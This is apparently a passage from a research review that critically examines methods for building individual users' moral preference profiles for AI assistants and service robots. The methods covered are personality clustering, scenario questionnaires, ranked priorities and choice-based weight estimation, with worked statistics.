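The outcomes came from ten further questions about how often the students did certain things online, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Three questions were about violating other people's privacy, such as using a friend's photo without permission. Three were about copyright infringement, and four were about caution, such as reading a website's privacy policy before registering. Caution is the least obviously a moral matter of the three, because a student who skips the policy mostly puts their own data at risk.

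### Two clusters and four

In the data-driven analysis, Ward's method suggested two groups, and k-means then placed 210 students in one and 107 in the other. The larger group scored higher on honesty-humility, idealism and conscientiousness and lower on Machiavellianism, narcissism and relativism. The researchers named the larger group "virtuous" and the smaller one "opportunist". The clustering had a silhouette score of 0.3.

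The model-driven analysis used k-means with K set to four, because Ethics Position Theory has four types. The groups had between 75 and 86 members, and the silhouette score fell to 0.20. The paper describes both this score and the earlier one as acceptable, but by the usual rule of thumb the earlier score is weak and 0.20 is too low to count even as weak.

The label "model-driven" also overstates the theory's role. The second analysis used the same seven scales as the first, five of which are unrelated to Ethics Position Theory. The researchers used the theory to set the number of groups and, afterwards, matched the groups to its types. The algorithm mostly didn't divide people by idealism and relativism, and nothing in the procedure required it to.

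The published F values show this. An F value compares the differences between group averages with the spread inside the groups. It converts into the share of the variation that group membership accounts for:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{df_1 F}{df_1 F + df_2}$$

The degrees of freedom, $df_1$ and $df_2$, are 1 and 315 for two clusters and 3 and 313 for four. Alfieri and colleagues report only the F values, so the percentages below were calculated for this report.

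| | Two clusters | Four clusters |
|---|---|---|
| **Scales used to form the clusters** | | |
| Honesty-humility | 48.9% | 49.1% |
| Narcissism | 44.6% | 43.1% |
| Machiavellianism | 35.7% | 37.0% |
| Idealism | 12.1% | 17.3% |
| Relativism | 6.3% | 15.3% |
| Conscientiousness | 6.2% | 38.7% |
| Normativism | 0.7% | 42.4% |
| **Reported behaviour** | | |
| Privacy violation | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Copyright infringement | 8.7% | 8.3% |
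| Caution | 2.0% | 3.5% |

The two clusters mainly separate honest, modest students from manipulative, self-admiring ones. In the four-cluster solution, idealism and relativism distinguish the groups less than any of the other scales do, even though the theory defines its types by those two dimensions.

As a result, some of the groups fit their types loosely. The "sensible" group was matched to exceptionists, who should be low in idealism, but its average idealism was −0.02, almost the same as the sample average. The "virtuous" group was matched to absolutists, who should be low in relativism, but its average relativism was only −0.11. The researchers named the group matched to situationists "legalist", which is odd because situationists judge each case without a fixed rule. They concluded that the four groups only partially confirmed the theory and called them "a work in progress".

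### How well the clusters predicted behaviour

The four clusters predicted behaviour no better than the two. Extra groups always explain a little more variation by chance. After the standard adjustment for this, the four clusters explained slightly less of the variation in privacy (6.5% against 7.4%) and copyright (7.4% against 8.4%), and slightly more in caution (2.6% against 1.7%). On privacy violation, only the opportunists differed significantly from the other groups, so the four clusters effectively separated users into two groups.

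With a share of 7.6%, the groups overlap a great deal. The opportunists' average for privacy violation was 0.58 standard deviations above that of the virtuous students. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen opportunist reports more privacy violation than a randomly chosen virtuous student about two times in three, compared with one in two if the groups did not differ. The figures printed beside these averages, 0.066 and 0.093, must be standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average, because the group sizes and the F value imply a standard deviation of about 0.96 within each cluster. The paper labels them standard deviations, which would mean that the groups hardly overlapped.

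Guessing the average of each student's cluster is also only modestly better than guessing the sample average for everyone. It reduces the typical error by about 4% for privacy and copyright, and by 1% for caution.

In the clusters' favour, the outcome scales were short and noisy, with reliabilities between 0.66 and 0.70, and no predictor can explain noise. With noise excluded, the two clusters account for about 12% of the variation in privacy violation and 13% in copyright infringement. Grouping also loses information. Cutting a bell-shaped score into a top third and a bottom two-thirds loses about 40% of the variation it could have explained, so the seven scores might have predicted behaviour better without any clusters, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

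Other features of the study probably make the result look stronger than it is. Each outcome combines three or four questions, and by the averaging formula given earlier, the clusters would explain only about 4% to 5% of the variation in answers to a single privacy question. The students also reported everything themselves in one sitting, and nobody observed their behaviour. A student who is willing to admit to manipulating people may be equally willing to admit to using pirated software. The researchers tested the clusters on the same students who had supplied the data, so there was no held-out test. All the outcomes concerned life online, so the study gives no evidence about offline matters such as queues or thermostats.

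### Why 98.7% correct classification is weak evidence

The 2022 paper also reports a discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates known groups and then uses it to predict each person's group. The analysis classified 98.7% of the students correctly, or 98.1% with cross-validation. For the four-cluster solution, the figures were 96.8% and 95.3%.

But "correctly" here means in agreement with k-means, which had assigned the students to clusters using the same seven scores that the discriminant analysis used to predict those clusters. With two groups, k-means draws a flat boundary halfway between the centres. Discriminant analysis also draws a flat boundary, so it can easily find nearly the same one. Cross-validation doesn't fix this, because k-means had used every student's scores to create the labels. The 98.7% shows that the clusters occupy different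 regions of the space, which k-means guarantees. It is not evidence of whether an opportunist will download a pirated film.

The tests on the seven scales have the same flaw. Chen and Witten drew 100 points from a single bell-shaped cloud with no groups in it and used k-means to divide them into three clusters. The resulting centres were necessarily well separated. Across 2,000 such datasets, an ordinary significance test found significant differences between the clusters far too often. Clustering half of the data and testing the other half didn't fix this, because assigning the second half's points to clusters still required their own scores. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) calls using the same data both to form clusters and to test them "double dipping".

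The large percentages in the upper part of the table describe the clusters, and they would be large even if students varied smoothly from one extreme to the other. The three behaviour figures are smaller, but they are the informative ones because Alfieri and colleagues did not use the behaviour questions to form the clusters.

Two Romanian studies show how easily researchers can miss the distinction. Constantin, Luca and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Medical Practice*, gave 277 doctors, dentists and students a questionnaire on five moral orientations, including relativism, legalism and Machiavellianism. The participants also answered "Yes", "No" or "It depends" to 35 clinical dilemmas. K-means clustering produced four profiles with a silhouette score of 0.71, far above Exosoul's. A discriminant analysis classified 76.4% of people correctly, which the paper presented as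 validation of the profiles. The two figures are hard to reconcile because clusters that far apart should be easier to recover than Exosoul's.

A follow-up paper published in August 2026, *Ethical Decision-Making in Entrepreneurial Dentistry* (Constantin, Cucui-Cozma and colleagues, 2026), withdrew the claim. It states that the classification accuracy is a check of internal consistency, not independent validation, because it was calculated from the data used to form the clusters. It also states that nobody had tested the profiles on other people or on resampled data. The share of "It depends" answers was one of the clustering variables, so differences between the profiles in how often people hedged are also circular.

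The same project ran one test that avoids the circularity, a regression that used the five orientations to predict how often each person would answer "It depends". The orientations explained 4% of the variation, which wasn't statistically significant. The grouping therefore had a high silhouette score even though the orientations could barely predict answers to concrete dilemmas.

The profile names are also questionable. One group of 84 people scored low on every moral orientation. The 2025 paper called them "Ethical Purists", and the 2026 paper renamed them "Low-Integration Idealists". An assistant could infer little from either name about what these people want.

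### Segments based on choices

Researchers can also form groups from the choices people make. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to each make 11 choices between two imaginary AI systems. Each system displayed four of 11 ethical attributes, such as privacy, transparency or solidarity. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one setting to imagine for all 11 choices: medical treatment, a bank loan or education.

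They then used latent class analysis, which assumes that the population contains a number of hidden classes, each with its own weights for the attributes. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the sums of a class's weights for the attributes that systems A and B display, a member of that class chooses A with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

The analysis estimates the weights, the size of each class, and the probability that each person belongs to each class. These probabilities are an advantage over k-means, which labels someone on the border of a group as firmly as someone at its centre. The researchers chose four classes because that number scored best on a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

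The published weights imply how often each class would choose a system that displays privacy over an otherwise identical one that displays solidarity.

| Class | Share of people | Strongest preference | Would choose privacy over solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy | 83% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Justice and fairness | 56% |
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility, weakly | 50% |
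| Safety conscious | 8% | Avoiding harm | 66% |

An assistant would benefit considerably from knowing that a user is privacy-centric, but hardly at all from knowing that a user is in the largest class. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people in this class trust institutions to oversee AI, but participants who clicked through the task without much thought would produce the same flat weights.

Sorting people into four classes improved predictions only slightly. Based on the reported log-likelihoods, a model with one set of weights for everyone gave the actual choices a typical probability of 50.9%, and the four-class model gave them 52.6%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Both figures come from the data used to fit the models, so the models would probably predict new choices less well.

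Country and the setting people were asked to imagine predicted which class they belonged to, but age, gender, attitude to AI and knowledge of AI did not. Other things being equal, about 17% of people who imagined medical treatment were safety conscious, compared with about 4% of those who imagined applying for a loan. People were assigned to settings at random, so the two groups should have been similar beforehand. The class therefore partly reflects the setting in the question, and a user classed as safety conscious when asked about medical treatment might be classed differently when asked about a loan.

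### Why Exosoul changed its method

The 2022 paper described its findings as "very promising" and set out a plan to improve the clusters by adding scales for traits such as dogmatism, sadism and moral disengagement. A year later, a largely different team from the same project abandoned the questionnaire instead. Alfieri and colleagues complained that it predicted poorly, and the percentages above support them, at least for software that has to make decisions for one person. The 7.6% figure is equivalent to a correlation of a little under 0.3, which would be respectable in personality research.

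The team objected to judgmental labels and also wanted users to give reasons for their choices, which a personality score doesn't record. They switched to a scenario questionnaire, the basis of the 2024 proposal by Donati and colleagues, in which users give a reason with each choice. The switch changed both the questions, from traits to situations, and the profile, from the group to the individual. If the new questionnaire predicts better, a further experiment would be needed to tell which change caused the improvement.

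## Asking users about concrete situations

The questionnaire that Exosoul adopted in 2023 asks people what they would do in everyday situations. Alfieri and colleagues wrote 13 short scenarios, some online and some offline, each ending in a yes-or-no question. In one, the queueing machine at a post office breaks down just as the user is leaving. A messy line forms, a clerk starts writing numbered cards by hand, and the user must say whether they would stop and help. Others ask whether the user would hand in a wallet containing €1,000 and no ID, or make a small donation to Wikipedia.

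After each answer, the user rates from 1 (very little) to 5 (very much) how much four considerations influenced the choice: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, personal experience and respect for the law. Users therefore give their reasons directly, whereas researchers had to infer them from people's choices in the Moral Machine. Someone may help the clerk out of sympathy for the people waiting or because they will be in the same queue tomorrow, and these motives could lead to different choices in other situations.

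Moral theory still determines which reasons a user can give, although the researchers call the method mainly bottom-up. The four considerations come from crossing two distinctions in moral philosophy, personal versus social and consequences versus rules. Personal experience represents personal rules, on the view that people develop their own principles from experience. A user who helped because it seemed unfair to leave one clerk with all the work would have no obvious way to record that reason.

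### What the pilot found

The pilot, in Italian, had 122 participants, of whom 88 finished. They took 26 minutes on average, or two minutes per scenario, so each scenario took about as long as the whole EPQ-5.

Alfieri and colleagues checked whether each scenario brought out the consideration it was designed to test. In the scenario meant to test respect for the law, users say whether they would enter an unattended private park through its open gate and steal some ripe fruit. Of the 88 people, 76 said no, and they gave the law an average rating of 4.04. The researchers took this as a sign that the scenario worked. But the same people rated personal experience at 4.01, so the scenario barely separated the two.

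In another scenario, users say whether they would tell an acquaintance about a lie that is damaging the acquaintance's reputation. The 14 people who would not tell rated personal experience slightly higher (4.43) than the consequences for themselves (4.36), although the paper presents those consequences as their main reason.

The average rating for personal experience was above 4 in every case the paper reports. The researchers acknowledged that this made the rating uninformative and proposed replacing it with two ratings, one for how gratifying the choice was and one for how it would look to other people.

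The yes-or-no answers have a similar problem. The published tables show how the 88 people answered five of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Majority answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one's own exam grades through an online trick | No | 94% |
| Donate to Wikipedia | No | 89% |
| Take the fruit | No | 86% |
| Tell the acquaintance about the lie | Yes | 84% |
| Urge a roommate to shower less during water rationing | Yes | 80% |

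A baseline that predicts the majority answer for everyone would be right 87% of the time on these five scenarios. On the fruit question alone, forecasting an 86% chance of "no" for everyone gives a log loss of about 0.40, which a profile has to beat. The other eight scenarios may divide people more evenly. The word "steal" in the fruit question probably pushed some people towards "no", and a later version asks about grabbing one fruit instead.

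### From an answer to a stored disposition

That later version comes from the 2026 paper by Donati and colleagues on how software could turn such answers into a profile. They represent a moral preference as a disposition, a property that appears only under the right conditions. A fragile glass would break if someone dropped it on a hard floor, and it is fragile even if nobody ever does. Likewise, a helpful person is someone who would help if another person needed it. Philosophers have found many counterexamples to such if-then definitions, mostly cases where something interferes. Donati and colleagues therefore write all the relevant conditions into the "if" part, so the model needs a fairly complete description of each situation.

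The designer of the questionnaire supplies that description, and the user need not see it. The first part lists true-or-false features, which for the fruit scenario include "private property", "no one observing" and "presence of desirable object". The second part gives each available action a number from 1 to 5 for each of the four considerations that the user also rates. The 2026 model broadens respect for the law to compliance with social norms and keeps personal experience, despite the pilot.

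In the paper's example, a user takes a fruit and then rates their reasons.

| | Others | Oneself | Social norms | Personal experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's description of taking a fruit | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Designer's description of leaving it | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| This user's reasons for taking one | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The model first checks whether the user's reasons fit the action. It compares the user's ratings $u_i$ with the designer's numbers $v_i$ for the chosen action:

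$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i \min(u_i, v_i)}{\sum_i \max(u_i, v_i)} = \frac{1+4+1+3}{1+5+1+5} = 0.75$$

The example sets the threshold at 0.7, so this answer passes. The model then stores a disposition: in a setting with these features, and with these two actions available, the user chooses the action described as (1, 4, 1, 3). If the answer had failed, the model would have stored nothing. In the 2024 paper, Donati and colleagues left this check to an unspecified "oracle". In that paper, a user who stole the fruit and gave the law a low rating was labelled "law defying", which is about as judgmental as the labels the group had just abandoned.

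The stored disposition contains the designer's four numbers for the action and none of the user's. Two people who take the fruit for somewhat different reasons therefore get identical entries if both pass the check. Users' ratings make up four-fifths of the questionnaire, but in this model they only determine whether an answer is kept.

They may also lead the model to reject useful answers. Suppose a user leaves the fruit only for fear of being caught, and rates the considerations 1, 5, 5 and 3. The similarity to the designer's description of leaving it is 11/19, or 0.58, so the model discards a sincere refusal. The paper's own post office example has the same problem. In it, a helper has ratings of 5, 2, 2 and 5 and is expected to behave similarly in similar situations. Elsewhere, the paper suggests describing the act of helping as (5, 2, 4, 1). The similarity is 10/16, or 0.63, which would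 fail the 0.7 threshold.

The designer's numbers are only illustrations, but the pilot suggests that good numbers are hard to guess. The description of leaving the fruit sets consequences for others at 5 and for oneself at 2. The 76 people who actually refused gave average ratings of 3.42 and 3.76, placing consequences for themselves higher. However, Donati and colleagues allow a builder to relax the check until every answer passes, or to write separate descriptions for different users.

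### Applying a disposition to a new situation

An assistant will rarely meet a situation exactly like one in the questionnaire. When no stored disposition matches, Donati and colleagues suggest that the assistant could do nothing, choose at random or use the disposition whose situation differs in the fewest features. They leave this choice to the builder and hope that software will eventually learn a rule from examples.

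One simple rule would be to choose the new action most similar to the one the user chose before. Suppose an assistant knows only its user's answer about the fruit and must decide whether to swap queue slots with the man in the wheelchair. The 2026 paper describes swapping as (4, 4, 4, 5) and not swapping as (4, 4, 2, 2). With these numbers, the assistant would swap for a user who left the fruit and keep the slot for a user who took it.

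Another designer could reasonably disagree with the second description. Keeping one's place is normal behaviour in a queue, and the user loses nothing by it, so (4, 2, 4, 2) seems at least as good a description. Using it instead reverses both decisions.

| Similarity to the user's earlier choice | Swapping | Not swapping, as the paper describes it | Not swapping, as redescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
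| User who took the fruit | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| User who left the fruit | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Nothing about either user has changed. A different rule might be less sensitive, but any rule that compares actions by these numbers will depend on the person who wrote them. That person therefore makes part of the moral judgment that Exosoul was meant to leave to the user, in a part of the system that the user may never see.

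The list of features has a similar effect. Donati and colleagues discuss a variant in which fruit also lies on the ground, and they expect the visible waste to change some people's answers from no to yes. Their list of features for the original scenario doesn't include waste, so unless the designer adds it, the model will treat the two situations as identical.

The model also allows a third option to change someone's choice between the first two. Someone offered an apple, a peach and a pear might choose the apple, but choose the peach if there is no pear. This is realistic, but it weakens the case for applying an answer about two options to a situation with three.

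The model also doesn't store how strong a disposition is, though philosophers usually treat dispositions as matters of degree. A user who nearly took the fruit gets the same entry as one who would never consider it. The model therefore gives no probabilities, but Donati and colleagues plan to explore probabilistic rules.

### Ranked profiles for service robots

Robotics researchers have proposed a simpler kind of profile, in which users state their priorities directly. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot guiding Alice through a shopping mall. Alice has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask the robot to take him to the pharmacy. Both users have ranked, from 1 to 5, how much priority different people should get in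 this setting.

| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The robot adds up the ranks that apply to each person. Alice's ranks give her own request 4 + 3 = 7 and Bob's 2. Bob's ranks give Alice's request 5 + 3 = 8 and his own 4. Both profiles favour Alice, so the robot keeps guiding her. It reaches this decision through a simulated negotiation that reveals one more condition in each round. If neither side concedes, the robot uses a default rule such as first come, first served.

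The ranks can depend on the place. Filippone and colleagues use the same kind of profile for their negotiating robots, and their example user ranks injured people 3 at an airport and 4 in a hospital. Moving from the airport to the hospital changed the result for 16 of 45 pairs of invented users. Setting ranks by context makes the profile more realistic but less general, since the user has to supply new ranks for each context. Filippone and colleagues hope to predict preferences in one context from those in similar ones, but have not yet built this.

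Adding ranks also assumes more than the user has said. In Alice's profile, an elderly person in a hurry scores 5, the same as someone with a health condition. Alice's ranking shows that she puts health first, but not that age and hurry together should count as much as health. Fitting numerical weights to her choices could test whether they should.

The designer's views enter this scheme through the list of priorities. Every item gives precedence to some group, and the lowest rank is 1, so a user who believes that people should wait their turn cannot say so. Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that designers may unconsciously build their own ethics into the list, and they recommend involving ethicists or groups of users in writing it.

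### Prediction tests so far

Reichert and colleagues' robot gave the expected result in all 90 cases, and Filippone and colleagues' robots did so in all 360 runs. In both studies, the researchers invented ten users, worked out by hand what each pair of profiles implied, and checked that the software's results matched. This is a sensible test of the software, but there were no real users who could object to the results. Both papers list the lack of real users' profiles as a limitation. A thesis from the University of L'Aquila, *Ethics-based Automated Negotiation in the Decision-making of Autonomous Systems*, proposes a tool that would generate questionnaires to collect such profiles.

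The scenario questionnaire has real respondents, but Alfieri and colleagues didn't test whether it predicts anything. Even with the pilot data, a researcher could run a rough held-out test by predicting each answer from the same person's other 12 and comparing the result with the majority answer. Repeating this without the four ratings would show whether people's reasons improve the predictions beyond what their choices provide. Holding back all the online scenarios at once would test whether the profile works across domains. Alfieri and colleagues had begun a larger survey in 2023, but the 2026 paper contains no data.

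Research on other kinds of choices gives some reason to trust people's explanations of how they decide. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes or films, and then explain how they had chosen. The researchers compared these explanations with the process that best fitted the choices. The explanations were often highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted, but accuracy varied a lot between people. A profile might therefore need to rely on the ratings more for some users than for others.

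There is more reason to doubt that people would do what they say. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, found "rather mixed" evidence that answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict real moral behaviour. It adds that many of the studies measured both the answers and the behaviour only once, which makes any link harder to detect. Those dilemmas mostly involve sacrificing one person to save others, so questions about queues and fruit may predict behaviour better.

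*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) found that real moral choices could dramatically contradict hypothetical ones, but that the gap narrowed as people were given more information about the situation. Exosoul's scenarios are only a few lines long, so adding detail might bring users' answers closer to what they would really do. The added detail would also lengthen a questionnaire that more than a quarter of the pilot's participants did not finish.

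## Estimating a user's moral weights from choices

In the shopping-mall example, Alice ranked her own priorities. A builder can instead show a user pairs of cases, ask which case in each pair should take priority, and calculate the weights that best fit the answers, so the user doesn't have to assign numerical weights.

Much of the research on this method concerns donor kidneys. Participants choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. A personal assistant will never face that decision, but researchers have collected more than 300 such choices from each of several dozen people, enough to fit a separate model to each person.

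### From two patients to a probability

The builder describes each patient by a list of features, such as the number of dependent children and the years spent on the waiting list. Each feature $F$ has a weight $\beta_F$ that belongs to one user. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, write the model as

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose }A)}{P(\text{choose }B)}=\sum_F \beta_F\,(A_F-B_F)$$

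where $A_F$ and $B_F$ are the two patients' values on the feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model, and it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the options. If $S$ is the sum on the right, the probability of choosing A is $1/(1+e^{-S})$. The latent class analysis of choices between AI systems used the same curve, but there everyone in a class shared one set of weights.

Suppose a user's weights are 0.5 per dependent child and 0.2 per year waited. Patient A has two more children than patient B but has waited three fewer years. Then

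$$S = 0.5\times 2 + 0.2\times(-3) = 0.4 \qquad P(\text{choose }A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4}}\approx 0.60$$

The ratio of the weights describes how the user trades one factor against the other, so one child counts for as much as 2.5 years of waiting. The overall size of the weights reflects how consistently the user applies that trade-off. Doubling both weights raises the probability to 0.69, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.98, while the ratio stays the same in both cases.

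Large weights therefore don't necessarily mean strong moral feeling. A user who cares a great deal about both patients and agonises over every choice may well have small weights. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) similarly warn that if people prefer a younger patient to an older one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that treating the younger one is worth nine times as much.

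To fit the weights, a program looks for the values that make the user's actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising log loss on those choices. Suppose the user above in fact chooses patient B. A common method corrects each weight in proportion to the size of the error and the patients' difference on that feature:

$$\beta_F \leftarrow \beta_F + 0.1\,(y-p)(A_F-B_F)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of choosing A, $y$ is 1 if the user chose A and 0 otherwise, and 0.1 is the step size. The weight on children falls from 0.5 to 0.38, the weight on waiting rises from 0.2 to 0.38, and the model now predicts only a 41% chance that the user will choose patient A. The program repeats this over all the answers until the weights settle. Unlike k-means, it can't get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Noothigattu and colleagues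 used a nearly identical curve and fitted separate weights for each of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine.

### The feature list is a moral assumption

The feature list determines which reasons the model can represent. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, each patient has eight features: child dependents, life years gained from the transplant, years on the waiting list, risk of rejection, obesity, hours of work after the operation, alcohol consumption before diagnosis, and past violent crimes. If a user would favour a patient who had once donated a kidney to a sibling, their choices cannot show it.

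Noothigattu and colleagues described each outcome in the Moral Machine with 23 features, including counts of 20 character types such as female doctors and male athletes. They call the list potentially contentious, question whether gender and profession should help decide who dies, and note that the list omits the probability and degree of harm. Kuilman and colleagues, who scored Moral Machine visitors against moral theories, ignored gender, fitness and social status. Only the model by Noothigattu and colleagues would therefore include a weight for a visitor's consistent choice to save doctors.

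A builder who leaves a feature out of the choices makes a moral decision before the user answers anything. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation, and almost all of them said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. The kidney studies don't show these features. Leaving them out is easy to defend, but it means that a model of a prejudiced user would look the same as a model of a fair-minded one, while a purely descriptive profile would have to include the prejudice.

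Including a feature can also change how people choose. One interviewee said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, but began to treat them as a sign of quality of life when a comparison displayed them. A survey would have recorded only the choice, which seemed to give weight to work.

A language model can also propose the features. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in a set of moral dilemmas, then condense them into ten dimensions, such as privacy, which ran from "public" to "private". The method then estimates a user's weights on those dimensions. After each choice, the user sees in plain language what the model would infer from it and can remove or change the inference.

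In an experiment with 450 people, restricting the model to these dimensions improved its predictions of held-out moral choices, and using people's corrections improved them further. The corrections help because a single choice between options that differ in ten ways is weak evidence of how much any one difference matters to the person. The feature list still contains a moral assumption, much of which the method leaves to the language model and to whoever wrote the instructions, which asked, for example, which action was more ethical.

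### How many choices a model needs

Estimating weights for more features requires more comparisons from each user. Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 20 voters with known weights, estimated those weights from the voters' choices, and checked whether the estimated and true weights led to the same group decision among five options. With ten features, the decisions matched 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. These figures overstate the accuracy of the individual models, because errors about different voters partly cancel out in a group decision. With ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, increasing the number of voters from 20 to 40 raised the match rate from 84.3% to 89.3%.

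Real Moral Machine visitors each answered only about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights to be estimated, so many different sets of weights would fit one person's choices equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few to model an individual accurately. Later researchers improved the predictions by pooling information across people.

Noothigattu and colleagues also describe a project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, in which donors, recipients, volunteers and staff chose which organisation should receive a donation. Many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models of individual participants predicted choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

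The best-documented figures for kidney allocation come from *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed two studies from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). People in those studies judged 60 pairs of patients a day for ten days. Removing repeated questions and failed sessions left 15 people with about 383 answers each in the first study and 40 people with about 330 each in the second. The researchers fitted a separate model to a random 70% of each person's answers, roughly 270 choices in the first study and 230 in the second, and tested it on the other 30%. The linear model predicted 90% of the test answers correctly in the first study and 89% in the second.

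The held-out pairs were split off at random, which makes the test easier, and many of the pairs were easy choices too. Patients in the first study had four features with three possible values each. In about 37% of random pairs, one patient is at least as good as the other on every feature and better on at least one, assuming that people prefer more dependents, more years of life, less drinking and fewer crimes. If the models got all of those pairs right, their accuracy on the pairs with a trade-off was about 84%.

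A program with no information about the user could also get those easy pairs right, and would score about 69% if it guessed on the rest. Average weights for the whole group would probably do better. Cousins and colleagues report only individual models, so their results don't show how much of the 90% comes from knowing the person.

### Choosing the next question

Few users of an assistant will answer 270 questions, so builders want to learn as much as possible from each answer. Active learning chooses each new question based on the earlier answers. With the weights in the worked example, a patient with two more children scores the same as one who has waited five more years, so either choice will shift the estimated exchange rate between children and years of waiting. If one patient has both the two extra children and the five extra years, the model already gives that patient an 88% chance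 of being chosen, and the answer will probably add little.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared choosing questions at random with two adaptive methods. One selects the pair closest to a tie under the current model. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks the range of plausible models and selects the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the model most. The researchers simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons, and tested each fitted model on 1,000 new ones.

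When the simulated people had stable linear preferences, both adaptive methods beat random questions. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers made the people more realistic:

| Change to the simulated person | Adaptive questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Preferences change partway, five features | The Bayesian method often recovers and moves ahead within 10 to 20 questions |
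| Preferences change after 20 or 30 answers, ten features | Often no better, and sometimes worse |
| Decides by if-then rules, but the model is linear | Slightly better with many features, similar or worse with few |
| Uses features missing from the list | Smaller advantage as more features are missing |
| Random error in each answer | The Bayesian method is still better |
| Weights vary from one answer to the next | Almost no advantage |

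An adaptive method chooses questions that would be informative if its current model were roughly right. If the model is wrong, the method can waste the user's time on uninformative questions, whereas random questions at least cover the whole range. These results come from simulations, so they show when adaptive questioning could fail but not how often it does with real people. Mixing in some random questions would be a sensible compromise and would also provide a fair test set.

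Adaptive methods also tend to select questions about near-ties, which can reflect either indifference or conflict. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate indifference with a runaway trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and conflict with one that will kill either 1,000 strangers or the person's mother. If the user has to pick one option, the standard model represents both cases as a probability near 50%. An assistant should treat them differently, since an indifferent user won't mind what it does and a conflicted one may mind a lot. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when they didn't say whether they were indifferent or conflicted.

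Flanigan and Si also object that some preferences concern a whole pattern of decisions, such as wanting a rule not to harm one group disproportionately. Asking more questions does not solve this problem. What such a preference implies for one case depends on what happens in the others, and Flanigan and Si prove that the most extreme preferences of this kind cannot be detected from separate pairwise choices. An assistant's user could easily want something similar, such as paying the carbon contribution on about half of their train journeys. Whether the assistant should pay it today would then depend on what it did last week, and in a model fitted to isolated choices, this user would only appear inconsistent.

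### How twenty people explained their kidney decisions

The linear model assumes that each additional child or year counts the same, whatever else is true of the patient. Keswani and colleagues interviewed people in the first half of 2024 to examine whether they think this way. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee. They said which features should matter, chose between patients in three comparisons, and explained their reasoning. The first comparison set two features they had called relevant against each other. The other two came from earlier research in which people had often changed their answers.

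Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. These interviewees would rank a patient with three children equally with a patient who has one, while a linear model with a weight of 0.5 per child would predict a 73% chance of their choosing the patient with three. Others ignored waiting time until it approached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

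Some participants gave a feature more or less weight depending on the patients' other features. Two said that a patient's children mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough to make this likely. Another gave waiting time more weight in the third comparison than in the second because the patients in the third were more alike in other ways. A linear model with fixed weights can't represent either pattern.

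People also combined the features differently. One participant looked first at years of life and considered dependents only if the years were close. A few counted points for each patient, sometimes giving extra weight to the features they thought most important, which is fairly close to a linear model. When the interviewers described five strategies, many participants said assigning weights was closest to what they did, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. This is a good reason to estimate weights from choices instead of asking for them.

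Four people changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining themselves, and six expressed uncertainty about their decisions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a model should capture people's considered rules and leave out the noise in how they apply them. They also think if-then rules alone would not be enough, because covering every situation might take too many to manage.

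The study shows that people describe their reasoning in ways that a linear model can't express, but three choices per person are far too few to test how well linear models predict choices. People may also make their reasoning sound neater than it was when they explain it, and the researchers note that some participants described the policy they would recommend instead of how they had decided.

### Models built to follow the person's reasoning

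Cousins and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the interviewers, designed a model around these findings. It works in two steps. It first edits each feature with a rule learned from the user's choices, and then adds up the edited values and compares the patients:

$$P(\text{choose }A)=\sigma\!\left(\sum_F \big[h_F(A_F)-h_F(B_F)\big]\right)$$

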